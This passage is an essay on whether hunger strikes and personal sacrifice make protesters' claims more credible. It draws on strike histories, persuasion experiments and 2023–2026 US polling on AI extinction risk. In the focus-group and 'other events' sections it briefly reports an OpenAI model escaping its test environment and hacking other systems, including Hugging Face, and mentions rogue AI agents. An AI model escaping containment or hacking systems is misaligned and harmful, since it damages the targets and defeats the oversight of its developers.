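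### What the records of 1,441 strikes show

For *Starving for change*, Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008) collected reports of hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 in The New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. They found 1,441 strikes, about 70% of them in prisons. Around 43% of the demands concerned prison conditions or the justice system. Most strikes were small and brief, and the researchers judged them "relatively successful" against the state.

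Scanlan gave The Atlantic more exact figures, which Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013) reprints. Nearly 76% of strikers got at least some of what they wanted. About three-quarters of the protests ended voluntarily, usually because the other side had met some of the demands. Six per cent of hunger strikers died, although that figure may be the share of strikes in which somebody died. The two can differ widely, because a strike by 100 people counts as fatal even if only one of them dies.

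The threshold for the 76% figure, "at least some", is low enough to include a prisoner who demands his freedom and gets an extra visit. According to a study from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, prison authorities also typically reverse concessions later. That study counts greater awareness as a success, a standard almost any hunger strike would meet. According to the study, none of the Palestinian strikes it discusses failed completely, including a 2004 strike in which thousands of prisoners went without food for about 19 days and won none of their demands.

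The researchers could include only strikes that the press had covered, a small and unusual share of the total. Medical records from one American state's prisons show 292 hunger strikes between January 2005 and September 2015, or about 27 a year, while the dataset has fewer than 15 a year for the whole world. In that state's prisons, 71% of the strikes ended within three days, and few of those would get press coverage abroad. According to The Nation's *Starving for Justice*, there were dozens and perhaps hundreds of sustained strikes around the world in 2013, but only those in Guantánamo and California received significant coverage.

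Historians have a similar bias. In a research plan, *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, Biggs estimates that at least 10,000 Irish republicans went on hunger strike in those years. The six who died have received far more attention than all the others together.

The press is more likely to report hunger strikes in which someone dies, so the true death rate is almost certainly well below 6%. The effect of selective reporting on the success rate is harder to guess. If newspapers favor strikes that win something, hunger strikes will look more successful than they are, just as selective memory can make warnings backed by personal sacrifice look more reliable. But the press may also miss many easy victories, such as when a prison governor gives in on the second day, before the strike becomes news.

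Hagesæter (2014), in *Achieving justice by starvation*, used another set of media-reported strikes to study what predicts concession, surrender, death and a forced end. Coalition governments were more willing to make concessions, but whether a government is a coalition has no bearing on whether a striker is right. States also seemed to learn from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths. Strikers had a slightly better chance of winning concessions in non-democracies, which is surprising because Biggs argues that suffering works best on rulers who answer to voters and face a free press. Both could be right, since Biggs focuses mainly on persuading a distant public, and a dictator can release one prisoner without persuading anyone.

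### The suffragettes

The modern history of hunger strikes began in July 1909, when Marion Wallace-Dunlop refused to eat in London's Holloway Prison until she was treated as a political prisoner. A court had sent her there for stencilling a passage from the Bill of Rights on a wall in Parliament. The authorities released her after 91 hours. Hundreds of other campaigners for women's right to vote followed her example over the next five years.

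The government did not want to free every suffragette who refused food for four days, so in September 1909 prison doctors began force-feeding them, usually through a tube. This kept the women from starving but made them more famous, according to History News Network (2006). In Biggs's terms, the women had made a voluntary sacrifice, and the government added unequal harm.

In 1910 Winston Churchill, then home secretary, let suffragette prisoners wear their own clothes and gave them some other privileges, though not political status. In 1913 Parliament passed the law known as the Cat and Mouse Act, which let the authorities release starving women and rearrest them once they had recovered. The hunger strikes clearly changed how the state treated suffragette prisoners, but their effect on the larger demand, the vote, is much less certain.

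Opinion polling did not begin in Britain until 1937, so there are no data on how the hunger strikes affected public support for women's suffrage. Votes in the House of Commons are the nearest substitute. In May 1911, MPs voted 255 to 88 for a bill to give some women the vote, but in March 1912 they rejected a similar bill by 222 to 208. Suffragettes had smashed windows across central London earlier that month, and Irish MPs had turned against the bill because they feared it would delay self-government for Ireland. The fall in support therefore can't be attributed to hunger strikes.

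Women over 30 who met a property qualification won the vote in 1918, more than three years after the suffragettes had suspended their militant campaign. During the First World War, women had taken on a great deal of war work, and Parliament needed to change the voting rules for soldiers anyway. A much larger organisation of peaceful suffragists had also lobbied throughout. Historians still disagree about whether the militants brought the vote closer or delayed it.

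The tactic spread quickly. Gandhi, then a visiting lawyer, heard Wallace-Dunlop speak after her release, according to University at Buffalo (2020), and Irish republicans later took up hunger strikes. Century Ireland describes one of their clearest victories, at Mountjoy Prison in Dublin in April 1920. Sir John French, who headed the British administration in Ireland, decided to parole the hunger strikers who were awaiting trial and in danger. Officials mistakenly released convicts as well, and 90 men went free in three days, most of them after refusing to give their parole. French held hard-line views on Irish republicans, and nothing suggests that the hunger strikers changed his mind.

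### Ten deaths in the Maze

In 1976, Britain stopped treating newly convicted paramilitary prisoners in Northern Ireland much like prisoners of war. Republican prisoners, mostly from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), wanted that status back. They refused to wear uniforms, then to wash, and in 1980 went on a hunger strike that ended without a clear agreement.

Bobby Sands began a second hunger strike at the Maze prison on 1 March 1981. He and the men who joined him at intervals had five demands: their own clothes, no prison work, free association with one another, weekly visits and parcels, and the return of time off their sentences that they had lost by protesting. The independent republican MP for Fermanagh and South Tyrone died a few days after the strike began. Sands stood for the seat from prison and won it on 9 April. He died on 5 May, after 66 days without food, and nine more men had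 died by 20 August.

The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, refused to grant political status, and the prisoners never regained it. Families began to allow doctors to treat men who had lost consciousness, and the strike ended on 3 October. Within days the government let all prisoners wear their own clothes, and it later met several of the other demands at least partly. Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013) says that the Crown made no concessions, which is true of political status but not of the prisoners' demands as a whole.

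Elections give the best evidence of what the strike did to opinion.

| Election | Result |
|---|---|
| European Parliament, Northern Ireland, 1979 | Just under 34,000 votes for a candidate standing for prisoners' rights |
| Fermanagh and South Tyrone, April 1981 | Sands wins with 30,492 votes to 29,046 |
| Irish Republic, June 1981 | Two republican prisoners win seats |
| Fermanagh and South Tyrone, August 1981 | Sands's agent wins with 31,278 votes to 29,048 |
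| Irish Republic, February 1982 | Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, wins about 1% and no seats |
| Northern Ireland Assembly, October 1982 | Sinn Féin wins about 10% |
| UK Parliament, Northern Ireland, June 1983 | Sinn Féin wins about 13% |

Sands's victory astonished the world, but he didn't need many people to change sides. In 1979, two Irish nationalist candidates had together won about 53% of the constituency's votes. Sands, who had no nationalist rival, won 51%. After he died, his agent won the seat with 786 more votes than Sands had received. The main candidate for the unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, got 29,046 votes in April and 29,048 in August, by which time ten men had starved to death.

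The strike seems to have swayed mainly people who were already sympathetic. Some who had wanted a united Ireland but kept their distance from the IRA now voted for its allies. It is hard to say how many, because Sinn Féin had not been contesting elections and had no earlier vote share to compare. The 34,000 votes of 1979 were about 6% of the total, but Sinn Féin had urged people to boycott that election, so the figure probably understates existing support.

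The strike's most lasting effect may have been the decision to stand for election. Sands had shown republicans that they could win, and Sinn Féin began to build a party machine. High unemployment, anger at the security forces and frustration with the moderate nationalists also helped the party. The British and Irish governments signed the Anglo-Irish Agreement in 1985 partly because they were concerned about Sinn Féin's growth. The agreement gave Dublin a formal say in Northern Ireland's affairs. IRA recruitment also rose after the deaths, as Waging Nonviolence notes.

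There is little sign that the deaths won over the British public. The opposition Labour Party supported the government's refusal to grant political status, and Parliament passed a law to stop other prisoners from standing for election as Sands had. Polls that used the same question about the prisoners before and after the strike don't seem to be available for Britain or the Irish Republic, so the evidence for the Republic has to come from election results. Two prisoners won seats there at the height of the strike, but Sinn Féin won none eight months later.

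### Two fasts in India

On 19 October 1952, Potti Sriramulu, a follower of Gandhi, stopped eating to demand a separate state for speakers of Telugu, who shared the state of Madras with speakers of Tamil. The prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was wary of drawing borders by language so soon after the partition of British India along religious lines. Sriramulu died on 15 December. Crowds attacked trains and government buildings, and the police shot several people dead. Four days after Sriramulu's death, Nehru announced the creation of a state of Andhra, which was formed the following October. It did not include the city of Madras, which Sriramulu had also wanted.

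Few hunger strikes have affected policy as visibly as this one. It also encouraged other language groups to press for their own states, and in 1956 India redrew many of its state borders along linguistic lines.

But Andhra was already likely to become a state before Sriramulu's fast. Nehru's Congress party had supported linguistic provinces for decades before independence, and in 1949 a committee that included Nehru accepted that Andhra had the strongest case. The party did badly in the Telugu districts in the 1952 elections. Another campaigner had fasted for over a month in 1951 without getting a state. Sriramulu's death probably affected when Andhra was created more than whether it was. Nehru may also have learned more from the riots than from the fast, because the riots showed that many people felt strongly, not only one man. There seem to be no polls that could show whether the death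 changed anyone's opinion or brought out existing anger.

Anna Hazare's 2011 campaign received favorable television coverage. Hazare, a 73-year-old social activist, wanted a powerful independent ombudsman, the Lokpal, to investigate corrupt officials. He fasted in Delhi in April and stopped after four days, when the government agreed to let campaigners help draft the law. He disliked the government's bill and began a second fast in August. The police arrested him on the first morning, which brought large crowds onto the streets. He ended the fast after 12 days, when Parliament accepted three of his demands in principle.

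Parliament passed a weaker law in December 2013, and the first ombudsman took office in March 2019, nearly eight years after the first fast. Both fasts would count as successes in a dataset that recorded only how they ended. Governments had been introducing bills for such an ombudsman since 1968 and letting them lapse, so Hazare can reasonably claim some credit for the one that passed. He was also lucky in his timing, because scandals over telecom licences and the Commonwealth Games had already made corruption the main political issue.

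Some of Hazare's allies founded the Aam Aadmi Party in 2012, against his wishes. It won 28 of the 70 seats in Delhi's assembly the next year and 67 in 2015. Those results show that many voters in Delhi cared about corruption and liked the new party, but not how many would have felt the same if Hazare had never fasted.

### Fasts against nuclear weapons and climate change

All these strikers wanted something for themselves or their own community. The closest precedents for people who fast over AI are the much rarer protesters who fast because they think humanity is in danger.

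On 6 August 1983, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, a small group of activists in California, France and West Germany began the Fast for Life. They meant to fast until the nuclear powers took a real step towards ending the arms race. They stopped after about 40 days, although no nuclear power had taken such a step. In November, NATO began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

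No opinion data on the Fast for Life seem to exist, and an effect would have been hard to detect because the fasters had little public support left to win. Polls had shown since 1982 that most Americans favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for one in May 1983. Public support was not enough to bring about a freeze.

In September 1986, Charles Hyder, a solar physicist who had worked for NASA, began a fast alone in the park opposite the White House. He demanded that the United States commit to eliminating its nuclear weapons by 2000. He lasted about seven months, which was possible because he weighed around 300 pounds at the start, so the number of days is a poor way to compare how much two hunger strikers sacrificed.

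Soviet television made a hero of Hyder, while American news organisations paid him much less attention. Both were covering the same man, so the difference must have come from what each country's media wanted to show. The United States never made the promise. In December 1987, it agreed with the Soviet Union to abolish a class of missiles, but the two governments had been negotiating over them for years. Nothing suggests that Hyder influenced the treaty, and no pollster seems to have asked Americans about him.

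Climate activists in Germany have gone on hunger strike for both a modest demand and an ambitious one. The modest demand was for a public meeting with the three leading candidates for chancellor. A group of young people began that strike near the parliament in Berlin on 30 August 2021, a few weeks before a federal election. Most of them gave up, but two continued and finally stopped drinking as well. They ended the strike after Olaf Scholz promised to talk to them after the election. He won, and he met them in November. The meeting changed no climate policy, but people from the strike later founded Last Generation, the group that blocked German roads from 2022.

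Wolfgang Metzeler-Kick, an engineer, began the second strike in March 2024, and several others joined him. They asked Scholz for a public statement rather than a law or a meeting. They wanted him to say that climate change put the survival of human civilisation in extreme danger, and that there was already too much carbon dioxide in the air for any more emissions to be safe. Scholz asked them to stop and declined to make the statement. The last of them gave up in June, after some had gone without solid food for months.

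No poll seems to have measured the effect of either strike on German opinion, and election results don't show it. The Green Party won 14.8% in September 2021, more than in the previous election but far less than it had polled in the spring. Floods had killed more than 180 people in western Germany that July, and the party's candidate had a difficult campaign. Any effect of a hunger strike by a few people in a park would be too small to detect among changes of that size.

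According to the Atlantic article that quotes Scanlan, hunger strikes work best when there is an obvious solution and when bystanders join in. Fasts about threats to humanity usually lack an obvious solution. A prison governor can open a cell door, but no president could have ended the arms race alone, and no chancellor can stop the world's emissions. Only one of the four fasts got what it asked for, which was a conversation.

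### Grievances and factual claims

Imagine two prisoners on hunger strike. One says that his cell is too cold to sleep in, and the other says that a comet is about to hit the Earth. A prison governor without a thermometer can learn something about the cell from the first man's fast, because the man knows how cold he feels and would be unlikely to starve himself over a slight chill. Suppose he has a 2% chance of fasting if the cold is unbearable and a 0.02% chance if it is only unpleasant. His fast then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of unbearable cold. The second man's fast is equally good evidence that he is sincere, but the governor needs astronomical observations to find out whether he is right about the comet.

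The first man has a grievance, a complaint about how others treat him. His suffering is evidence for it because he is claiming, in part, that he suffers. The same goes for Biggs's lunch-counter protesters and, judging by the demands in the 1906–2004 dataset, for most hunger strikers. Observers who learn from these cases to take hunger strikers seriously are right about grievances, but they could easily apply the same lesson to factual claims, where it doesn't hold.

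A protest sometimes demonstrates what the protesters claim. Opponents of women's suffrage often argued that women were too delicate for politics. Every suffragette who endured repeated hunger and force-feeding was a counterexample. A fast over nuclear weapons can't work this way, because the protesters' endurance has no bearing on how probable a nuclear war is.

Suffering isn't enough to justify a grievance either. It shows how much people mind their treatment, but not whether they deserve better. Saddam Hussein went on hunger strike for 19 days in 2006, while on trial for crimes against humanity. The Maze prisoners proved that they cared about political status, but whether men convicted of bombings and shootings should have had it was a moral and political question. People who agreed that the men were brave disagreed about the answer.

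The historian Ian Miller, quoted by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, writes that a hunger striker's death "goes some way towards validating dissident political perspectives", because those perspectives seem to have been worth dying for. Audiences often react this way. Their inference works when the claim is that prison conditions are unbearable, but fails when the claim is that a government is illegitimate or a technology is deadly.

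Many protests combine a grievance with a factual claim. Someone who fasts over nuclear weapons or AI may be saying both "You are risking my life without asking me" and "The risk is high". The fast is good evidence of how strongly that person objects, and a democracy has reason to care about strong objections even when they rest on a mistake. But the fast does not settle how large the risk is.

The German strike of 2024 shows how easily the two become confused. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit for a given chance of keeping warming below a given limit. At the time, their estimates left some room for an even chance of staying below 1.5 degrees, but none for a stricter limit or near certainty. Metzeler-Kick's claim therefore depended partly on physics and partly on how much danger is acceptable. His hunger strike could show how he felt about the danger without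 changing the estimates.

A hunger strike's success could be evidence for a factual claim only when the opponent privately knows whether the claim is true. Suppose a company would give in to a hunger striker 12% of the time if its own safety tests looked alarming, and 10% of the time if they looked fine, because it dislikes bad publicity either way. The likelihood ratio for alarming tests would be 1.2 if the company gave in and 0.98 if it refused. Either result would be weak evidence, and an observer would do better to ask for the test results.

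The Berlin climate hunger strikes of 2021 and 2024 had different results because the strikers made different demands. The day before an election, a politician could promise the first group a meeting while giving up almost nothing, but the statement the second group wanted would have committed a government. The second group failed even though it fasted for longer and the scientific case that climate change is dangerous was at least as strong as in 2021.

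## How audiences respond to sacrifice

Historians can rarely tell whether the public believed past hunger strikers. Psychologists have studied the question more directly, though mostly with sacrifices much smaller than a month without food.

A careful observer would treat a protester's sacrifice as strong evidence that the protester is sincere, and much weaker evidence that the protester's claim about AI extinction risk is correct. Real audiences might instead ignore the sacrifice, or be so impressed by it that they accept the claim too.

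### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal. In one version he argued that courts should be more lenient, and in another that they should be stricter, which would be against his own interests. Other participants read the same arguments from a respected public official.

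When Joe asked for leniency, readers moved slightly away from his position. When he asked for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. He had the same knowledge of the courts in both versions, so readers seem to have responded to whether he stood to gain. But he lost nothing by giving the interview, so the experiment tests how readers respond to a speaker's interests, which is not quite the same as how they respond to sacrifice.

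*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) distinguishes two reasons listeners may distrust a speaker. They may suspect reporting bias, meaning that he knows the truth but won't say it, or knowledge bias, meaning that his background has kept him from learning the truth, so he could be honest and still wrong.

Participants read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned who was listening. A candidate speaking to environmentalists may just be pleasing the crowd, but one speaking to the company's supporters is not. Others learned about the candidate's past. A lifelong environmentalist may have looked only for evidence against the company, while a candidate with a business background would probably have needed a lot of evidence to turn against it.

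Readers found the speech more persuasive and the candidate less biased when he said the opposite of what they expected. When he said what they expected, their criticism depended on why they had expected it. They thought he was insincere if he was telling a crowd what it wanted to hear, but they could accept that he was sincere if he was a lifelong environmentalist. So people can distinguish insincerity from bias, at least when a researcher draws their attention to one of them.

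A hunger strike is good evidence against reporting bias, the possibility that protesters are misstating what they believe, but it doesn't address knowledge bias, the possibility that their beliefs are skewed. Ben Goertzel's complaint that Jacob Coxon had feared AI before he worked on it is about knowledge bias, so Coxon couldn't have answered it by giving up more equity.

Trust can also make people less careful. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, found that people who don't particularly enjoy thinking hard paid less attention to the quality of an argument when they thought the speaker was honest. If hunger strikes have the same effect, they could make some people less likely to examine the arguments for extinction risk, even though observers should examine those arguments when they are public.

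### Practising what one preaches

In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) proposed a reason why people should respond to costly acts. Children and newcomers learn most of what they believe from others, which leaves them open to manipulation by anyone who says one thing and believes another. Henrich proposed that learners protect themselves by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, acts that would be costly to someone who didn't hold the belief. If a man says a blue mushroom is safe to eat, learners should wait to see whether he eats one.

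In Henrich's model, a costly practice can make a belief more convincing to the next generation, and the people who adopt the belief then continue the practice. He used this to explain religious sacrifices such as celibacy and martyrdom. The cycle doesn't require the belief to be true, so a group could pass on a false belief for centuries.

Eating the mushroom is more informative than most costly acts because it also tests whether the mushroom is safe. If the man is still healthy the next day, onlookers have learned something about the mushroom as well as about him, whereas a hunger striker's health is not evidence about AI.

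Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) tested the theory in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, using data from a programme that promoted home solar panels in 58 American towns with 1.4 million residents in total. Volunteer organisers in each town encouraged their neighbours to sign up. Organisers who had panels installed through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't.

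The organisers chose whether to install panels, and those who did may also have worked harder or lived in sunnier towns. The researchers therefore ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants. Each participant read about an organiser either with or without panels. The organiser with panels was again more persuasive. Participants inferred that this organiser really believed in solar panels, and that inference accounted for the effect. The result also held for four other unusual behaviours.

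Participants in the solar panel study took the organiser's own purchase as evidence of sincerity and then moved towards the organiser's view. That was reasonable, because a homeowner who has compared quotes and spent thousands of dollars on panels has probably learned whether they are worth buying. It would be less reasonable to respond the same way to a hunger striker who had learned about AI from the same articles as everybody else.

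Fasting protesters also aren't asking their audience to fast. The organisers did what they asked their neighbours to do, whereas Guido Reichstadter fasted to get Anthropic to stop building AI. A resignation is closer to Henrich's idea, because a researcher who says nobody should build dangerous AI and then stops building it is following their own advice. If the theory carries over to AI, resignations should persuade people more than fasts do, even when the fast is harder.

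Failing to act on one's own advice has the opposite effect. *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two online surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. If the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants found him or her less credible and were less willing to follow the advice. In 2019, the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the climate policies a researcher recommended. Researchers who had since cut their energy use recovered most of their credibility.

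A scientist's heating bill is no evidence of how much the planet will warm, though it is some evidence of how practical it is to use less energy, and participants may partly have had that in mind. But support for a carbon policy shouldn't depend much on how one of its advocates lives, so participants seem to have let their opinion of the person affect their opinion of the proposal.

AI companies' leaders may have a similar problem. Dario Amodei warns about a technology he also builds and sells. Someone who thinks like the participants in these surveys would probably take the same warning more seriously from Coxon. No experiment seems to have compared how audiences respond to the two.

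### What protest tactics do to support

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) call protest tactics extreme if observers see them as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Examples include blocking a highway and vandalising property. In six experiments, participants read about or watched protests over causes including animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their politics or earlier views on the issue.

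Participants thought the extreme protests were immoral, so they felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. A blocked highway is not evidence about how farmers treat animals, so rejecting the protesters' claims because of it is the same kind of mistake as accepting a claim because its advocate is suffering.

Members of Stop AI who blockade offices risk this reaction. A hunger strike doesn't fit the definition, because it harms only the striker and people can still walk into the building. Observers may still find it hard to identify with someone who has given up food, which would reduce their support even if they had no moral objection to the strike.

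The sociologist Charles Tilly thought protesters gain influence by displaying four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. His examples of commitment included "ostentatious sacrifice". Wouters (2019), in *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, tested these qualities, along with diversity, by showing people edited television reports of a demonstration. Protesters who displayed these qualities won more support, partly because viewers identified more with those protesters.

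Politicians may be harder to persuade through sacrifice. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed similar reports to elected officials in Belgium. The size of the protest and the protesters' agreement with each other affected the officials' views most. A hunger strike by one or two people shows as much commitment as a protest can, but it is very small. The AI protests are also weak on unity, since participants have asked for everything from a label to a permanent halt.

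No published experiment seems to have tested hunger strikes. The protest experiments also measured support for a movement, not belief in its predictions. People can have either without the other, so a study of fasts over AI would have to measure both.

### A focus-group test of warnings about AI

The research firm Engagious has tested whether people worry more about AI when its makers call it dangerous. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

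For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm removed the three executives and described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" but gave no figure for it.

Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, which also differed in other ways. For example, the second version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in responses came from the incident. The result is still plausible, because listeners may suspect the motives of an executive who warns about his own product, while a break-in that has already happened doesn't require them to trust anyone's motives.

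### US opinion before Coxon's resignation

Polls are the only evidence of how the wider public has responded to the recent protests. The best series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". YouGov first asked a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). The later figures in the table come from MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

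| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by about ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered almost fully. Most of the recovery came by June 2025, before anybody had fasted outside an AI company. Concern rose by two points between the last two rows, the period that includes the two autumn 2025 hunger strikes. With samples of about 1,100, a difference between two polls must exceed about five points to be clearly more than chance, so the strikes may have had a small effect or none.

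Answers to a different question followed the same dip. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Public opinion of AI was therefore already getting worse before Coxon resigned.

YouGov's question about concern over AI extinction is a poor measure of how likely people think extinction is. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* called the question ambiguous. "Concerned" could reflect how likely people think extinction is or how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the probability at 1% could honestly answer "very concerned", just as a protester who gives the same probability could sincerely go on hunger strike.

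Small changes in wording can also produce odd results. In a survey between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. When it asked about AI a month later, 45% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people may also think of AI more readily when a pollster mentions it.

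According to Android Central (2025), YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% must have given both answers. Those people may have imagined an AI that is dangerous without being smarter than humans, or they may not have thought about the questions for long.

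Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, got a much lower figure. Of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. These voters could be despairing, but more probably many of them agreed with a statement they don't really live by, which in Henrich's terms is a claim without any display to back it up.

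### US opinion after the resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026. Within a month, Americans had answered four major polls about AI, and the polls' headlines suggest that the country had become much more afraid.

The first poll was Politico's, for which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

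On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". On 8 October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

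The figures of 45% in April, 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of September are answers to three different questions, so they don't show that fear of extinction rose. Someone can think AI poses a moderate risk without being concerned about it, and many things could "potentially threaten" survival without being likely to end it.

In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), seven points more than AP-NORC found in October. A change of pollster and wording could easily account for the difference, yet one could use the same method to conclude from it that Americans had calmed down.

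Answers about policy vary just as much. In Politico's poll, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause its development, while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted to stop development until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% wanted to slow it down. Many people probably picked a pause in Politico's poll because it offered them nothing milder.

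Few questions allow a fair comparison between the months before and after the resignation.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm (published 30 March 2026) | 53% more harm (published 30 September 2026) |
| YouGov: concern about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concern about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

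The March figure, from Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), was reported as up 11 points from a year earlier. It stayed about the same over the next six months, which included the resignation. But the question is about daily life, and someone could come to fear extinction and still find AI useful at work. CBS News (2026) also polled Americans on 13–15 May, but the questions it released then were about jobs, regulation and the companies' motives, so they can't serve as a baseline for its September question about harm.

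The other two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among liberals rose by 19 points, far too much to be chance. But the rise is measured from 2023 and could have come at any time in the following three years, so it doesn't show that liberals reacted to Coxon.

Concern did not rise among conservatives. If a warning had persuaded people simply because it came from a credible insider, concern should have risen at least a little in both groups, whatever they believed beforehand. Liberals and conservatives may have followed different news or chosen whom to believe based on their politics. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction.

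Some of this division existed before September. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending humanity. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, found that the parties had already reversed positions on confidence in AI. By 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Politico's poll shows less division, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

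### Other events of the same weeks

Even a clear jump in concern would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because so much else was happening. News of the Hugging Face incident had spread during August, and more details about OpenAI's rogue agents came out as Politico published its poll. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Musk and Altman supported him. Quinnipiac introduced its poll results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Axios reported on 10 September that the companies were already worried about public dislike of AI and data centres before Anthropic's insiders spoke out.

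What an observer could learn about persuasion also depends on which of these events caused the alarm. If the rogue agents did, people were responding to something AI had done. If Amodei did, they were responding to a statement by a powerful man who gave up little by making it. The polls would be evidence about sacrifice only if Coxon caused the alarm, and even then people might have reacted to his years at OpenAI and Anthropic and hardly noticed the equity.

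A real effect could also be too small for polls to detect. If a third of American adults heard about the resignation, and one in ten of them went from unconcerned to concerned, national concern would rise by about three points, which two ordinary polls could easily miss. When a survey happens to be under way as news breaks, political scientists sometimes get around both problems by comparing people who answered just before with people who answered just after. Politico's interviews started five days too late for that comparison.

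### Sincerity, knowledge or both

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found that only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The samples were different and "trust" can mean many things, but many people must think these leaders mean their warnings and still not trust them. Participants in the river experiment saw the lifelong environmentalist in roughly the same way.

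People can also be afraid without believing the leaders. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders were sincere, at least about one in eight saw a risk without thinking the leaders believed in it. Their fear must have come from something else, such as the incidents, films or their own experience of AI.

No pollster seems to have asked whether people think Coxon or the hunger strikers are sincere or well informed. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which suggest that audiences treat a sacrifice first as evidence of sincerity. Participants credited the solar organiser with real belief, but not with special knowledge of engineering. People treat a sacrifice as evidence of knowledge when it also goes against the speaker's background, as with the businessman who attacked the polluter.

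Audiences who are convinced that a speaker is sincere also tend to move towards the speaker's view, and the experiments don't show that they move less when the speaker is in no position to know whether it is true. This habit works well enough with solar panels and mushrooms, where people who act on a belief have usually had some chance to check it. But it would lead audiences to overreact to a hunger strike by someone with no special knowledge of AI.

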